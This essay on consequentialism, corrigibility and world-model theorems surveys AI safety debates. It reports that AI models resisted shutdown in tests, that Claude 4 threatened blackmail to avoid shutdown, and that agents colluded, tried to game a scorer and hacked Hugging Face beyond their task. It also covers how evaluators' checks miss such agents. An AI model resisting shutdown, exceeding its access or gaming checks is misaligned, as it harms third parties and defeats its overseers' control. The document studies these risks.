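The philosopher Elliott Thornley criticises coherence arguments on different grounds. He argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off than some other available strategy would. The usual theorems assume that preferences are complete, so that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone might have no preference between working as a doctor and working as a musician, and still have none if the doctor's job paid another £100 a year.

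With a gap like this, the person could give up the better-paid hospital job for the orchestra, and then the orchestra for the hospital job at the old salary. They can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. An agent can follow this rule even if no single utility function represents its preferences.

### Disabling an off switch

Suppose a system will produce 10 units of something useful if it keeps running and none if its operators shut it down. The operators will press the off switch with probability 0.5. The system can disable the switch first, but doing so reduces its output by 1 unit.

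If the system cares only about units, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0 = 5, while disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The system therefore disables the switch, though it neither fears death nor dislikes its operators. If there is also a penalty of 20 for disabling the switch, disabling it is worth 9 − 20 = −11, while leaving it alone is still worth 5, so the system leaves it alone.

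| What the system cares about | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 | 9 |
| Units, with a penalty of 20 for disabling | 5 | −11 |
| The same, but with 1,000 units at stake | 500 | 979 |
| Units, with 10 in compensation for shutdown | 10 | 9 |
| Doing whatever it in fact does | Best if it does this | Best if it does this |

The last row is Shah's construction. We can fill it in only after we know what the system did, so it favours neither action in advance.

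A penalty also has to be large enough. With 10 units at stake, disabling the switch gains the system 4, so any penalty above 4 will deter it. With 1,000 units at stake, it gains 499, and a penalty of 20 would not deter it. The penalty must also cover the right actions. If the system in the 10-unit case could talk its operators out of pressing the switch by giving up 2 units, it would get 8 without incurring the penalty, which is more than the 5 it would get by leaving the switch alone.

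It also matters that the penalty applies to the act of disabling the switch. Suppose the system instead loses 20 only if the switch is broken at the end of the day. If it loses 1 more unit by repairing the switch, it can disable the switch in the morning and repair it in the evening, for a total of 8. The final state is what the designers asked for, but nobody could have stopped the system while the switch was disabled.

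The compensation row is a simple version of the "indifference" method, which Byrnes credits to Stuart Armstrong. If the system values shutdown as much as continuing to run, it has no reason to use resources to avoid shutdown. But it also has no reason to use them to repair the switch if it breaks by accident, a weakness Byrnes also mentions. With compensation above 10, the system would prefer shutdown and might try to make its operators press the switch.

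Thornley's own proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. In the example, such an agent prefers running on with the switch intact, worth 10, to running on with it disabled, worth 9. It has no preference between a long history and a short one, so it won't give up a unit of value to make the long one more likely. Thornley shows that, given some further conditions, such agents will not resist shutdown. He expects simple restrictions on preferences like this one to be easier to instil than an aversion to resisting shutdown, since what counts as resisting depends on complicated human preferences. For example, a system can avoid an early shutdown by satisfying its user or by manipulating them, but only manipulation counts as resisting.

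### Keeping humans in control

In his notes on Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation, Soares described the general difficulty as wanting a path that leads history to a narrow band of outcomes across a very wide range of circumstances, but that its operators can still redirect toward a different band.

AI safety researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people shut it down or change its goals. In the strict sense Byrnes uses, a corrigible system also repairs its shutdown switch if the switch breaks, and it doesn't press the switch itself or persuade anyone else to press it. He suspects corrigibility has been hard to specify partly because researchers tried to express it as a preference over future states.

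His alternative is a corrigible paperclip maximizer that scores each plan it considers on how well it fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and on how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". It combines the two scores and picks a plan that does well on both. The word "remain" is essential because a system that wanted humans to *end up* in control could disempower them now and hand power back much later, as with the switch it mends in the evening.

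Byrnes points out that people mix preferences in the same way and have still invented rocket engines. But an AI would have to learn what "in control" means and apply it in situations unlike any it had met, and he calls this a very important, hard and open question.

Commenters on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* doubted that the idea was new. One noted that earlier papers on corrigibility had already defined rewards or utilities over histories, and suggested that the focus on future states was only a simplification for thought experiments. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't read one of the papers. Since corrigibility remained unsolved in those papers, using histories instead of states can't be enough to solve it.

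A further objection is that human control depends on whether the system *would* stop if people wanted it to, including on days when they don't. Suppose a designer ranks histories, placing "no one presses the switch" at the top, then "someone presses it and the system stops", then "someone presses it and the system keeps going". The system then has a reason to make sure no one presses the switch. If the designer reverses the first two, it has a reason to get someone to press it. The designer wanted a press to *cause* a shutdown, but the ranking only favors histories in which pressing and stopping match. A later critic on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* likewise insisted that the AI must shut down when asked, without manipulating anyone over the button.

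Byrnes replied that one could rank histories by how corrigibly the AI behaves in them, and rank them lower if they involve manipulation. That would cover the case, but most of the difficulty would then lie in defining "corrigibly".

Preferences about control also put an AI at a disadvantage. Byrnes accepts that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about its operators. He attributes this to the strategic situation rather than a flaw in the design, since an AI that wants humans to flourish is also at a disadvantage against one that can freely remove the oxygen from the air. The disadvantage may be smaller among other agents, though. One commenter in a related discussion expected agents that visibly keep to rules to find partners more easily than agents known to pursue their goals by any means.

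A system might also remove its own scruples. If part of it pursues distant outcomes, that part may come to treat the rest as an obstacle. Byrnes answers that a plan to stop being corrigible would score badly on "the humans will remain in control", so the AI would reject it. This works because that preference covers the whole future. A system that only refuses to lie *now* might not object to building a successor that lies tomorrow. But a system that refuses to edit out such a preference may also resist its operators' attempts to change it, unless the preference includes an exception for them.

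### Whether Yudkowsky meant the far future

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argued that aligning future AI will be very hard, but not quite as hard as Yudkowsky thinks. One disagreement he listed was about consequentialist preferences. Byrnes was more hopeful about "impure consequentialism", in which a system cares about distant outcomes as well as other things. He took Yudkowsky to expect powerful AI to care only about future outcomes, and thought this explained why Yudkowsky calls corrigibility "anti-natural". Byrnes's hopes rest partly on this reading of Yudkowsky, which other people dispute.

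A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* replied that Yudkowsky never says this in the passages Byrnes linked to, and might well accept impure consequentialism. In his hospital example of coherence, Yudkowsky explicitly assumes that the person deciding cares only about how many lives are saved. He also allows that someone could coherently value the comfortable feeling of certainty while making a decision, though he thinks this would be an odd priority when millions of lives are at stake. The commenter admitted to once misreading Yudkowsky too, taking the coherence arguments to prove more about AI risk than they were meant to.

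A second critic read Yudkowsky as using "consequentialism" for the general fact that solving new problems usually takes some kind of search, and as expecting smart AI systems to have utility functions over whole trajectories. The critic suggested that Byrnes call his own concept "farfuturepumping". The critic also complained that it is easy to say an AI could have other preferences, but that Byrnes should write down the utility function and show how it trades them off. Doing so might show that a function with the desired properties is very complicated, and so unlikely to emerge from training.

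Byrnes conceded that he had no such function to offer. He was not persuaded about Yudkowsky, but he added a caveat to the essay. He tentatively guessed that Yudkowsky would answer any direct question about utility functions correctly but hadn't applied the answer to the rest of his views on AI risk. Byrnes thought that if Yudkowsky had applied it, he had communicated it badly, because several devoted readers had misunderstood him.

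MIRI's 2021 gloss supports the critics, because a process that searches paths through time and keeps the high-scoring ones could score a path for anything that happens along it. Yudkowsky's favourite example, the paperclip maximizer, may explain why so many readers thought of end results. For safety, the wording matters less than whether an AI's other preferences would survive as it became more capable. The first commenter came closest to agreeing with Byrnes's account on this point, describing an argument that an impure consequentialist would become a pure one by reflecting on itself, because its preferences compete.

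### Rejecting actions instead of perfecting goals

Carlsmith's essay is partly a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that current methods will produce AI systems with strange motives, and that a superintelligence pursuing strange goals would leave nothing of value. Carlsmith accepts that a system with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a roughly worthless world if it optimised for them hard enough. But he thinks we need systems that follow instructions and reject options such as deceiving people or seizing power, rather than systems whose long-term goals would be safe to optimise that hard.

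Such a system can still work towards distant outcomes. If someone tells it to make money over the next ten years, it plans for ten years because following the instruction means planning that far ahead. Carlsmith compares the system to a virtuous person who works tirelessly to save children because virtue requires it.

He also thinks rejecting bad actions tolerates more error than choosing the best future does. His analogy is an image classifier with a slightly odd concept of a cat. It can label nearly all ordinary photographs correctly, even if the most catlike image it could find would look nothing like a cat to us. Similarly, an AI might be motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that differs from honesty in some unusual cases. This AI is safe if the two concepts agree in the situations where lying would be dangerous.

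The best reply is that a planner searches for plans that score highly and pass the filter, whereas a classifier receives photographs at random. If forbidden methods work better than permitted ones, the highest-scoring plans that pass will tend to be ones the filter should have blocked. In the off-switch example, a system with a rule against disabling the switch moved on to persuading its operators. Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem and considers it one of the two biggest obstacles to corrigibility. The other is giving the rules the right weight, since the system will break a weak rule when the stakes are high, and an absolute rule may make it too cautious to be useful.

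Carlsmith grants that the problem would arise even for an AI with perfect human scruples, if it had enough ways to take over. He would therefore also limit those ways from outside, so that the rules have fewer routes to block and failed attempts carry a real risk for the AI. A slight preference for power would then not be enough to make a takeover worth trying. This approach is most plausible for systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help with research on making their successors safe. For systems much smarter than people, he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs with alien motives to reject power, and that we should stop depending on this as quickly as possible.

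## Whether reliable steering requires planning inside the system

Byrnes, Carlsmith and Yudkowsky disagree about what a powerful planner would care about, but all three discuss systems that plan. One reason to expect planning is that if a system reliably achieves difficult outcomes, something inside it must be planning. If that is right, the behavioural and structural accounts pick out the same systems, at least among powerful ones, and we could learn how a system works by watching what it achieves.

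Kumar read MIRI as claiming that only consequentialists, systems that choose actions by forecasting their results, can be outcome pumps. He doubted that MIRI would hold this without exceptions, since fires and some other things seem to be counterexamples. He suggested that the claim might apply only to outcome pumps that are robust enough or easy to point at a new target. Being easy to redirect can't be enough on its own, because a thermostat can be redirected by turning its dial and it doesn't forecast anything.

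Yudkowsky's advice to understand the work before the engines that do it left open whether reliable steering requires planning inside the system. But he thought the mechanism mattered in particular cases. He said people often object by citing some human who once did this kind of work harmlessly, and that to explain such a case, we have to look at the human engine and its circumstances.

### Garrabrant's question

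Kumar also asked Yudkowsky about Scott Garrabrant's 2019 question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, admitted that the question wasn't well specified. He wanted definitions of the two terms that would make the answer yes without making it trivial, as it would be if we defined agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce. He mostly expected that nobody would find such definitions.

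Garrabrant roughly defined the architecture as a system with a model of the world and a goal, which searches its possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. This is close to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. A giant lookup table can behave like an agent without this architecture, but Garrabrant didn't count it as a direct counterexample, because perhaps nobody could produce such a table without using an agent to fill it in. A program that prints every possible table doesn't refute the claim either, since someone still has to find the right one. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

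A commenter tested the conjecture on the Sphex wasp, which responds to a given stimulus the same way every time. If evolution counts as a search and the wasp's ancestral surroundings count as a model of the world, then something agent-like produced the wasp. The commenter thought the conjecture was probably provable under definitions this broad, because reliably getting a specific outcome requires information about that outcome. Garrabrant wanted to include evolution, but he suspected that evolution alone couldn't produce behaviour much more agent-like than the wasp's.

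The longer version may well be true, but it is much less useful for safety. Someone who knows that a search happened somewhere in a system's past still doesn't know whether the system will search when it meets an obstacle its makers never considered.

*Agent structure problem*, an online summary of this research, describes the weaker conjecture that a system with agent-like behaviour *probably* has agent-like structure. John Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on his own version. Other researchers have tried to make the conjecture precise, but the summary still describes it as pre-formal.

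### Forty obstacles

The simplest argument for structure is the size of the table a system would need without it. Suppose 40 things can each go wrong independently on the way to the customer's door, and the robot needs a plan for every combination. There are 2⁴⁰ combinations, so a table like Machine B's would need about 1.1 trillion rows, and each further obstacle would double that number.

| Yes-or-no obstacles | Rows in the table | Time to fill it at a million rows a second |
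|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

A table for 40 obstacles would take up 5.5 terabytes at five bytes a row, which fits on one large hard drive. But a small program that handles 100 obstacles can't be storing each answer separately, so it must be computing them. A commenter on Shah's twitching-robot argument reasoned similarly that storing an effectively random policy might take a table larger than the physical universe, so the AI systems people build must come from the small fraction of policies that have a shorter description.

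A system can compute an answer without searching over outcomes, though. A calculator can multiply numbers that nobody has multiplied before without trying out candidate answers. If each of the 40 obstacles has its own remedy, such as taking the stairs when the lift is broken, 40 rules cover all 1.1 trillion combinations. If all the walls of a maze connect to its outer wall, a robot can get from the entrance to the exit by keeping one hand on the wall. That rule works in far more mazes than any table could list, and it requires no map or forecasts.

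These shortcuts fail when the obstacles interact. If the stairs are sometimes locked when the lift is broken, the robot may need rules for pairs of obstacles, and 40 obstacles form 780 pairs. If any combination of obstacles can interfere with the fix for any other, the rules become as unwieldy as the table. Trying routes on a map is then the obvious compact method, although nobody has proved it is the only one. The argument from size is therefore much stronger evidence for planning when the parts of a problem depend on one another, as in a large engineering project, than when each part has a separate fix.

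### The good regulator theorem

In a more formal tradition, researchers study whether a successful system must contain a *model* of its surroundings. The best-known result is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. People often summarise it as the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system.

According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), Conant and Ashby's proof establishes much less. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which means it always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpret this mapping from states to actions as the model. But the mapping can assign the same action to every state. If a room stays at 20 degrees whenever the heater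 is on, a switch taped in the "on" position is a perfect regulator, and we can't learn what the switch could predict by calling it a model of the room.

### Reading a map out of an agent

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can see the current state. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, and the chances of moving between states never change. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action.

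Goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem is that anyone who can question the policy can calculate an estimate P̂ with

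|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot knows a sticky gate that opens on 70% of pushes, and a questioner offers it a choice. If it turns left first, it must push the gate ten times and have it open *at most* r times. If it turns right first, it must push ten times and have it open *more than* r times. The robot can't change how often the gate opens, so it does best by picking the more likely result. When r is 6, turning left succeeds only 35% of the time, so the robot turns right. When r is 7, turning left succeeds 62% of the time, so it turns left. If an optimal robot switches at seven, the questioner can infer that the gate opens on between 65% and 74% of pushes. The questioner recovers the whole map by repeating this for every action and state.

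The table gives the largest possible error when P is 0.5.

| Goal depth | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Even an agent that does very badly must encode fairly accurate probabilities if its failure rate holds for goals with a thousand subgoals. But it can still be ignorant of rare events. With a failure rate of 10% and a depth of 1,000 subgoals, the error bound for an event with probability 0.001 is 0.0015, which is larger than the probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard even if we couldn't tell from its policy that a rare accident is possible.

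The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal for goals it must reach with its next action, one can't learn anything about the probabilities from its policy. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best, not how good that action is.

They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

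This is an advance on the good regulator theorem because the recovered model can predict what would happen under plans the agent has never tried. But Richens and colleagues point out that they prove only that the policy *encodes* a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A version of Machine B could have a row for every address and every state of the streets. Someone could recover the street map by querying it, although the machine only copies out rows. The theorem applies to both that table and Machine A, so we can't use it to tell which one we have.

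The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent has a preference. The agent receives each goal from outside and needn't care about anything between requests. The theorem doesn't cover systems that are good at only one thing, either. The robot with its hand on the wall reliably reaches the exit, but we can't ask it to choose between two bets about gates. The theorem links knowledge to versatility, so it doesn't establish Kumar's inference from reliability to planning.

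A map already present in a capable system makes planning more likely in one respect, because training has less to add before the system can plan with it. Anyone who extracts the map and attaches a search program also has less to add.

### What the 2026 results add

Several papers have since relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. It also shows that, for deterministic agents, choices between two sequences of subgoals are enough.

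Cifuentes's extension to agents that can't fully see their surroundings seems, oddly, to imply that an agent must know its world even if every place looks the same to it. He explains that for the goals in his proof, wandering at random after the first move is optimal. The agent has to work out which of two results is more likely, but it doesn't have to find its way anywhere, and it may achieve its goal without noticing. If people instead define goals by what the agent can *observe*, an optimal agent in such a world needn't know the true probabilities. Competence on the goals in the proof therefore differs from what most people mean by steering.

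Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst case with an average over tasks and treats predictions as bets. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, an agent that bets the wrong way with probability w loses a fraction 0.75w of its best possible success rate. An average loss of 5% on such bets therefore means the agent bets the wrong way less than 7% of the time. Nayebi also proves that agents with partial information need memory. Suppose two junctions look identical, but a robot should turn left at one and right at the other. If its memory doesn't distinguish how it got there, it will treat them alike and go wrong at one of them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) covers the related case in which the agent isn't told which task or setting it is in, so it has to remember whatever it has worked out about this.

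Nayebi's conclusions depend on the tasks in the test. An agent has to keep track of a distinction only if some task penalises it for ignoring that distinction. Even perfect performance on his tests in a fully visible world reveals only what each action would lead to, which is enough for planning. It does not, in general, reveal what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

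*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a rebuttal. It considers agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal alone, and proves that unless such an agent is optimal, no upper bound below 100% on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. Small shortfalls can compound. If an agent's chance at each subgoal is 99% of the best possible, its chance at a sequence of 100 is about 37% of the best possible, and at 500 it is below 1%. We therefore can't assume that a real agent will keep the same failure rate as its goals get longer, and the argument for a very accurate model depends on long goals. The result is consistent with that of Richens and colleagues, whose theorem fixes a maximum depth.

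Lu and colleagues expect real agents to know only some parts of the world accurately. Someone buying a product online has to log in and submit the right form, but can be wrong about most other pages on the site. The paper gives a method for certifying that an agent's behaviour reflects the true probability of one transition. Outside the certified transitions, any model built from the agent's behaviour must differ non-trivially from the real world. The method needs the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent knows something we already know, but it helps little where the agent knows more than we do.

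### What training finds

None of these theorems depends on how the agent came about. But Yudkowsky's argument for expecting planning relies heavily on training, because he thinks the overlapping patterns that gradient descent finds also work outside the tasks that produced them. In his red-car analogy, developers might be able to make an excellent driver of red cars that *refuses* to drive blue ones, but not one that can't drive them. Similarly, he expects a system that gets good enough at science to have most of what it needs to manipulate people.

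Yudkowsky's evidence came partly from human brains, which have a region for vision but none for designing cars. He argued that people prove theorems by reusing abilities their ancestors needed for chipping hand axes and dealing with one another. He had made a similar case years earlier against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many domains. GPT-3 later generalised even more than Yudkowsky had argued AI would.

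A commenter on the transcript asked whether we could have observed anything else about humans. Natural selection never favoured proving theorems, so any creature that evolved as we did and later took up mathematics would have to reuse abilities it had for other purposes. Human mathematicians show that a mind can combine these skills, but they are weaker evidence about a network that developers train on mathematics from the start.

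Ngo thought GPT-3 supported his side in one respect, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He said he would have been much less optimistic if developers had first needed to train language models on complex tasks in simulated worlds. He expected that a network would not develop long-term memory if training never rewarded it, and he thought a network was very unlikely to start modelling itself without strong pressure to do so.

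He also pointed out that humans inherit little of what their parents knew and have to learn it again, which makes us more agentic than we would otherwise be. Developers can avoid this relearning in AI by copying a network's parameters. Yudkowsky agreed. A commenter disagreed, arguing that most of the human genome is junk, so it must have room to pass on more knowledge. Another replied that junk DNA is easy to carry because selection doesn't have to protect it from mutations, as it constantly does with useful information.

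Ngo and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether a system can have just a little of the ability to reason about its effects on the world. Ngo thought it could, and that the amount might depend on the training data. Yudkowsky answered that the amount matters less than the facilities needed to produce any at all. He compared this to making mRNA vaccines in the sixteenth century, when making one would have been almost as hard as making millions.

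Yudkowsky and Ngo each also described a bias that would lead people toward the other's view. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what two skills have in common will imagine them as more separable than they are. Ngo said that people who don't know how skills work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would expect any sentient creature to both see and hear. So unless we know the mechanisms, we can't settle the matter by intuition about which skills belong together.

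Ngo's argument is plausible for the kind of training he described. It still supports proposals such as Scientist AI, whose training would reward only accuracy, but it is much less reassuring about agents trained to complete long tasks.

### Persistence and novelty

In 2023, Nate Soares argued that the ability to do long tasks goes together with wanting things in a behavioural sense, meaning that the system keeps turning back towards an outcome whatever gets in its way. Long projects in an unpredictable world run into many obstacles, so a system that finishes them must be good at getting past obstacles. If a project meets 50 serious obstacles and a system gets past each one 90% of the time, it finishes about once in 200 attempts. At 99%, it finishes about 60% of the time.

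One objection is that this is nearly true by definition. Wanting in the behavioural sense is little more than the persistence that long tasks require, so we need a further argument to conclude that the system searches internally. On Soares's definition, a model that works stubbornly for a week to repair a program wants the program repaired, but it may want nothing once the work is done. And if wanting and ability rise together, models that handle longer and longer tasks without pursuing anything beyond them should make us less confident that broad, lasting goals come with the ability.

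Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett's 2024 report on misalignment gives a better reason to expect planning. Habits come from practice, and a system can't have practised on a problem that nobody has met. If it solves such a problem, it must have worked out what to do from something more general. The most natural candidate is a model of the world combined with a way of comparing actions.

Chess came up as a counterexample in the comments on their report. A chess program faces unfamiliar obstacles in almost every game, because its opponent is trying to create them, and it overcomes them without pursuing any goal outside the game. A neural network can also play at grandmaster level without a search program attached, although it may have learned to look ahead internally. Success in a new situation therefore doesn't prove that a system has goals in the wider world or that it uses search.

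But new chess positions are unfamiliar only in a limited way, because the rules never change and a network can train on millions of similar games. A research project may run into a kind of obstacle that resembles nothing in training, and the researchers may get only one attempt at it because the experiment takes a year. The less practice a system has had with similar problems, the harder it is to explain its success by habits alone. A general rule of thumb, like keeping a hand on the wall of a maze, might still explain it, so we would want to see the system succeed at several unfamiliar problems that no single rule could solve.

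## Judging whether an actual system is dangerous

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to run its servers and gives an evaluator a month to decide whether that is safe. No theorem establishes whether a capable agent plans, so the evaluator needs evidence about this particular agent. The evidence they look for will depend on where they think consequentialism is located.

If the consequentialism is in the plan, evaluators should read what the agent proposes and work out what would happen if someone carried it out. They might check whether the proposal gives the agent more access than the job needs or makes it harder to stop. If the consequentialism is in the cognition, they should examine the agent's written reasoning or its activations to find out which outcomes it represents and how it chooses among them. If it is in the path through time, they should run the agent in many different situations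 and record the outcomes.

Each method would miss some dangerous agents:

| Agent | Reading its proposals | Reading its reasoning | Testing it in varied situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes old backups out of habit when a disk is full | Catches it if the reader knows what the files are | Misses it, because the agent has no harmful outcome in view | Catches it if one test includes a full disk |
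| Hides a harmful step in 40,000 lines of code | Probably misses it | Catches it if the agent writes down its purpose | Catches it if the harm appears during the test |
| Behaves well only when it recognises a test | Misses it until real work begins | Catches it if the agent writes about being in a test | Misses it |

An agent that works for days is also hard to judge by its plan, because it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. An evaluator would want to use all these methods, but they can lead to different verdicts about the same events.

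### Interfering with a shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, the models received a message that using the command again would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later questions anyway. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the results for thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

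Palisade then told the models to allow a shutdown. GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72%. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

From the outside, this looks like the self-preservation that instrumental convergence predicts. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines why it happens. The company's interpretability team built a similar environment and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure than Palisade's. A run counted as compliant only if the model immediately used the command that would shut it down, so trying to save its work first counted as a failure. Each figure in the table comes from 1,000 runs.

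| What the team told the model | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it once it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, with shutdown only after it submits its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 runs each.

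The team had read Gemini's reasoning before rewriting the instructions. When the model failed to comply despite the warning in the second row, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or avoid losing its progress. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning, and 89% of the smaller number with one, it also wrote that it was unsure whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The new instructions tested the explanation this reasoning suggested. If the model had mainly been trying to survive, the threat of being wiped should have made a difference.

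The same path has two possible explanations that lead to different predictions. A model with a survival drive would resist shutdown whether or not it had work to do, while a model trying to finish its task would resist when shutdown interrupts the task and the instructions don't make clear which comes first. A Palisade researcher later agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks.

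That doesn't make it harmless, since the machine in the off-switch calculation had no fear of death and still disabled its switch for the sake of its output. A commenter on Google DeepMind's write-up said that this is what instrumental convergence means, and that instructions can block one unwanted method at a time but not all of them. For example, the commenter guessed that the improved instructions would not stop the same model from reporting its user to the government.

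A member of the team replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists being shut down because that would stop its current task. In the general kind, training has made the model tend to preserve itself whatever its task. He thought the experiment gave no evidence of the general kind, and that the narrow kind is much easier to manage because people can write limits into each task.

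The commenter didn't think the distinction mattered much, because a model could work out afresh in every conversation that staying on and gaining resources would help, even without a goal that lasts between conversations. Their disagreement then came down to whether people can control a model's goals by stating them. The commenter asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have prevented the resistance. The team member doubted it, because the model didn't know what the user intended in such a strange situation.

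Another reader questioned whether the original warning was ambiguous, arguing that if someone asked you to take a maths quiz and to let them have your pen if they came for it, you wouldn't hide the pen. One of the researchers instead compared the test to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and the player may well assume that getting round the voice is the puzzle. This analogy fits what Gemini wrote, but it also makes the test weaker evidence of what the model would do when it knew the situation was real.

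Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that upper limit, 100,000 shutdowns of such models under the same clear instructions would include about 300 failures.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to treat Palisade's results as strong evidence of catastrophic risk. Nothing in the test could cause significant harm, it was one study of a single task, most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and clearer instructions removed the resistance in Google DeepMind's version of the test. These are good reasons not to infer too much from the maths problems, but there is other evidence. Thorstad also describes a 2025 test in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Claude 4 then threatened to expose the affair. Models have also caused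 harm outside fictional settings.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private data. OpenAI did not know this at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

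The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR found that about 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the internal model as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

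Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents with these tasks looked for a way to fool the automated scorer instead. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they didn't think they could use it because they had read the paper and inferred that the scorer would check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version didn't include that check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

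METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked. Many were already confident that their tasks had no solution, and they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would contain clues about the scoring. Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the agents as breaking in to steal solutions to the benchmark.

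At least one important agent had a further reason for the attack. It had helped to organise the research into cheating and hoped that Hugging Face's computers were also running the programs the agents were supposed to break into. Other agents looked for a connection at its request and found none, after which it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Its record ends soon afterwards, so METR couldn't rule out that it had run out of time.

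The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. The agents wrote that the research would be broadly useful, and they were generally inclined to help other agents. However, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, pointed out one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another commenter noted that an agent whose discoveries had made the attack possible vetoed a plan to trick people into helping.

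### What each account would have caught

Yudkowsky's argument about plans explains much of this. His claim that most working plans are dangerous is strongest when ordinary methods can't achieve the aim, and OpenAI had unintentionally created that situation thousands of times. If 10,000 agents start and 35% have impossible tasks, 3,500 can pass only by a method the instructions forbid. An agent doesn't have to be unusual to use such a method, but it does have to keep looking for one instead of reporting that the task is impossible.

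But reading proposals would not have been enough, because nobody wrote down the whole plan. Agents divided the work, and a message from one of them might ask only for a status update or a list of results. An evaluator could have read many such messages without realising that they were part of an attack on another company.

On the behavioural account, we need to be careful about which outcome we measure. During the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. If we measured how well they steered towards passing their tasks, the attack on Hugging Face would score zero. Like Machine A with its outdated map, they made elaborate plans to get past a check that didn't exist. The harm came from what they did while pursuing an outcome they never reached. A better behavioural test would also record how much access they gained and how often they found another way when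 something blocked them.

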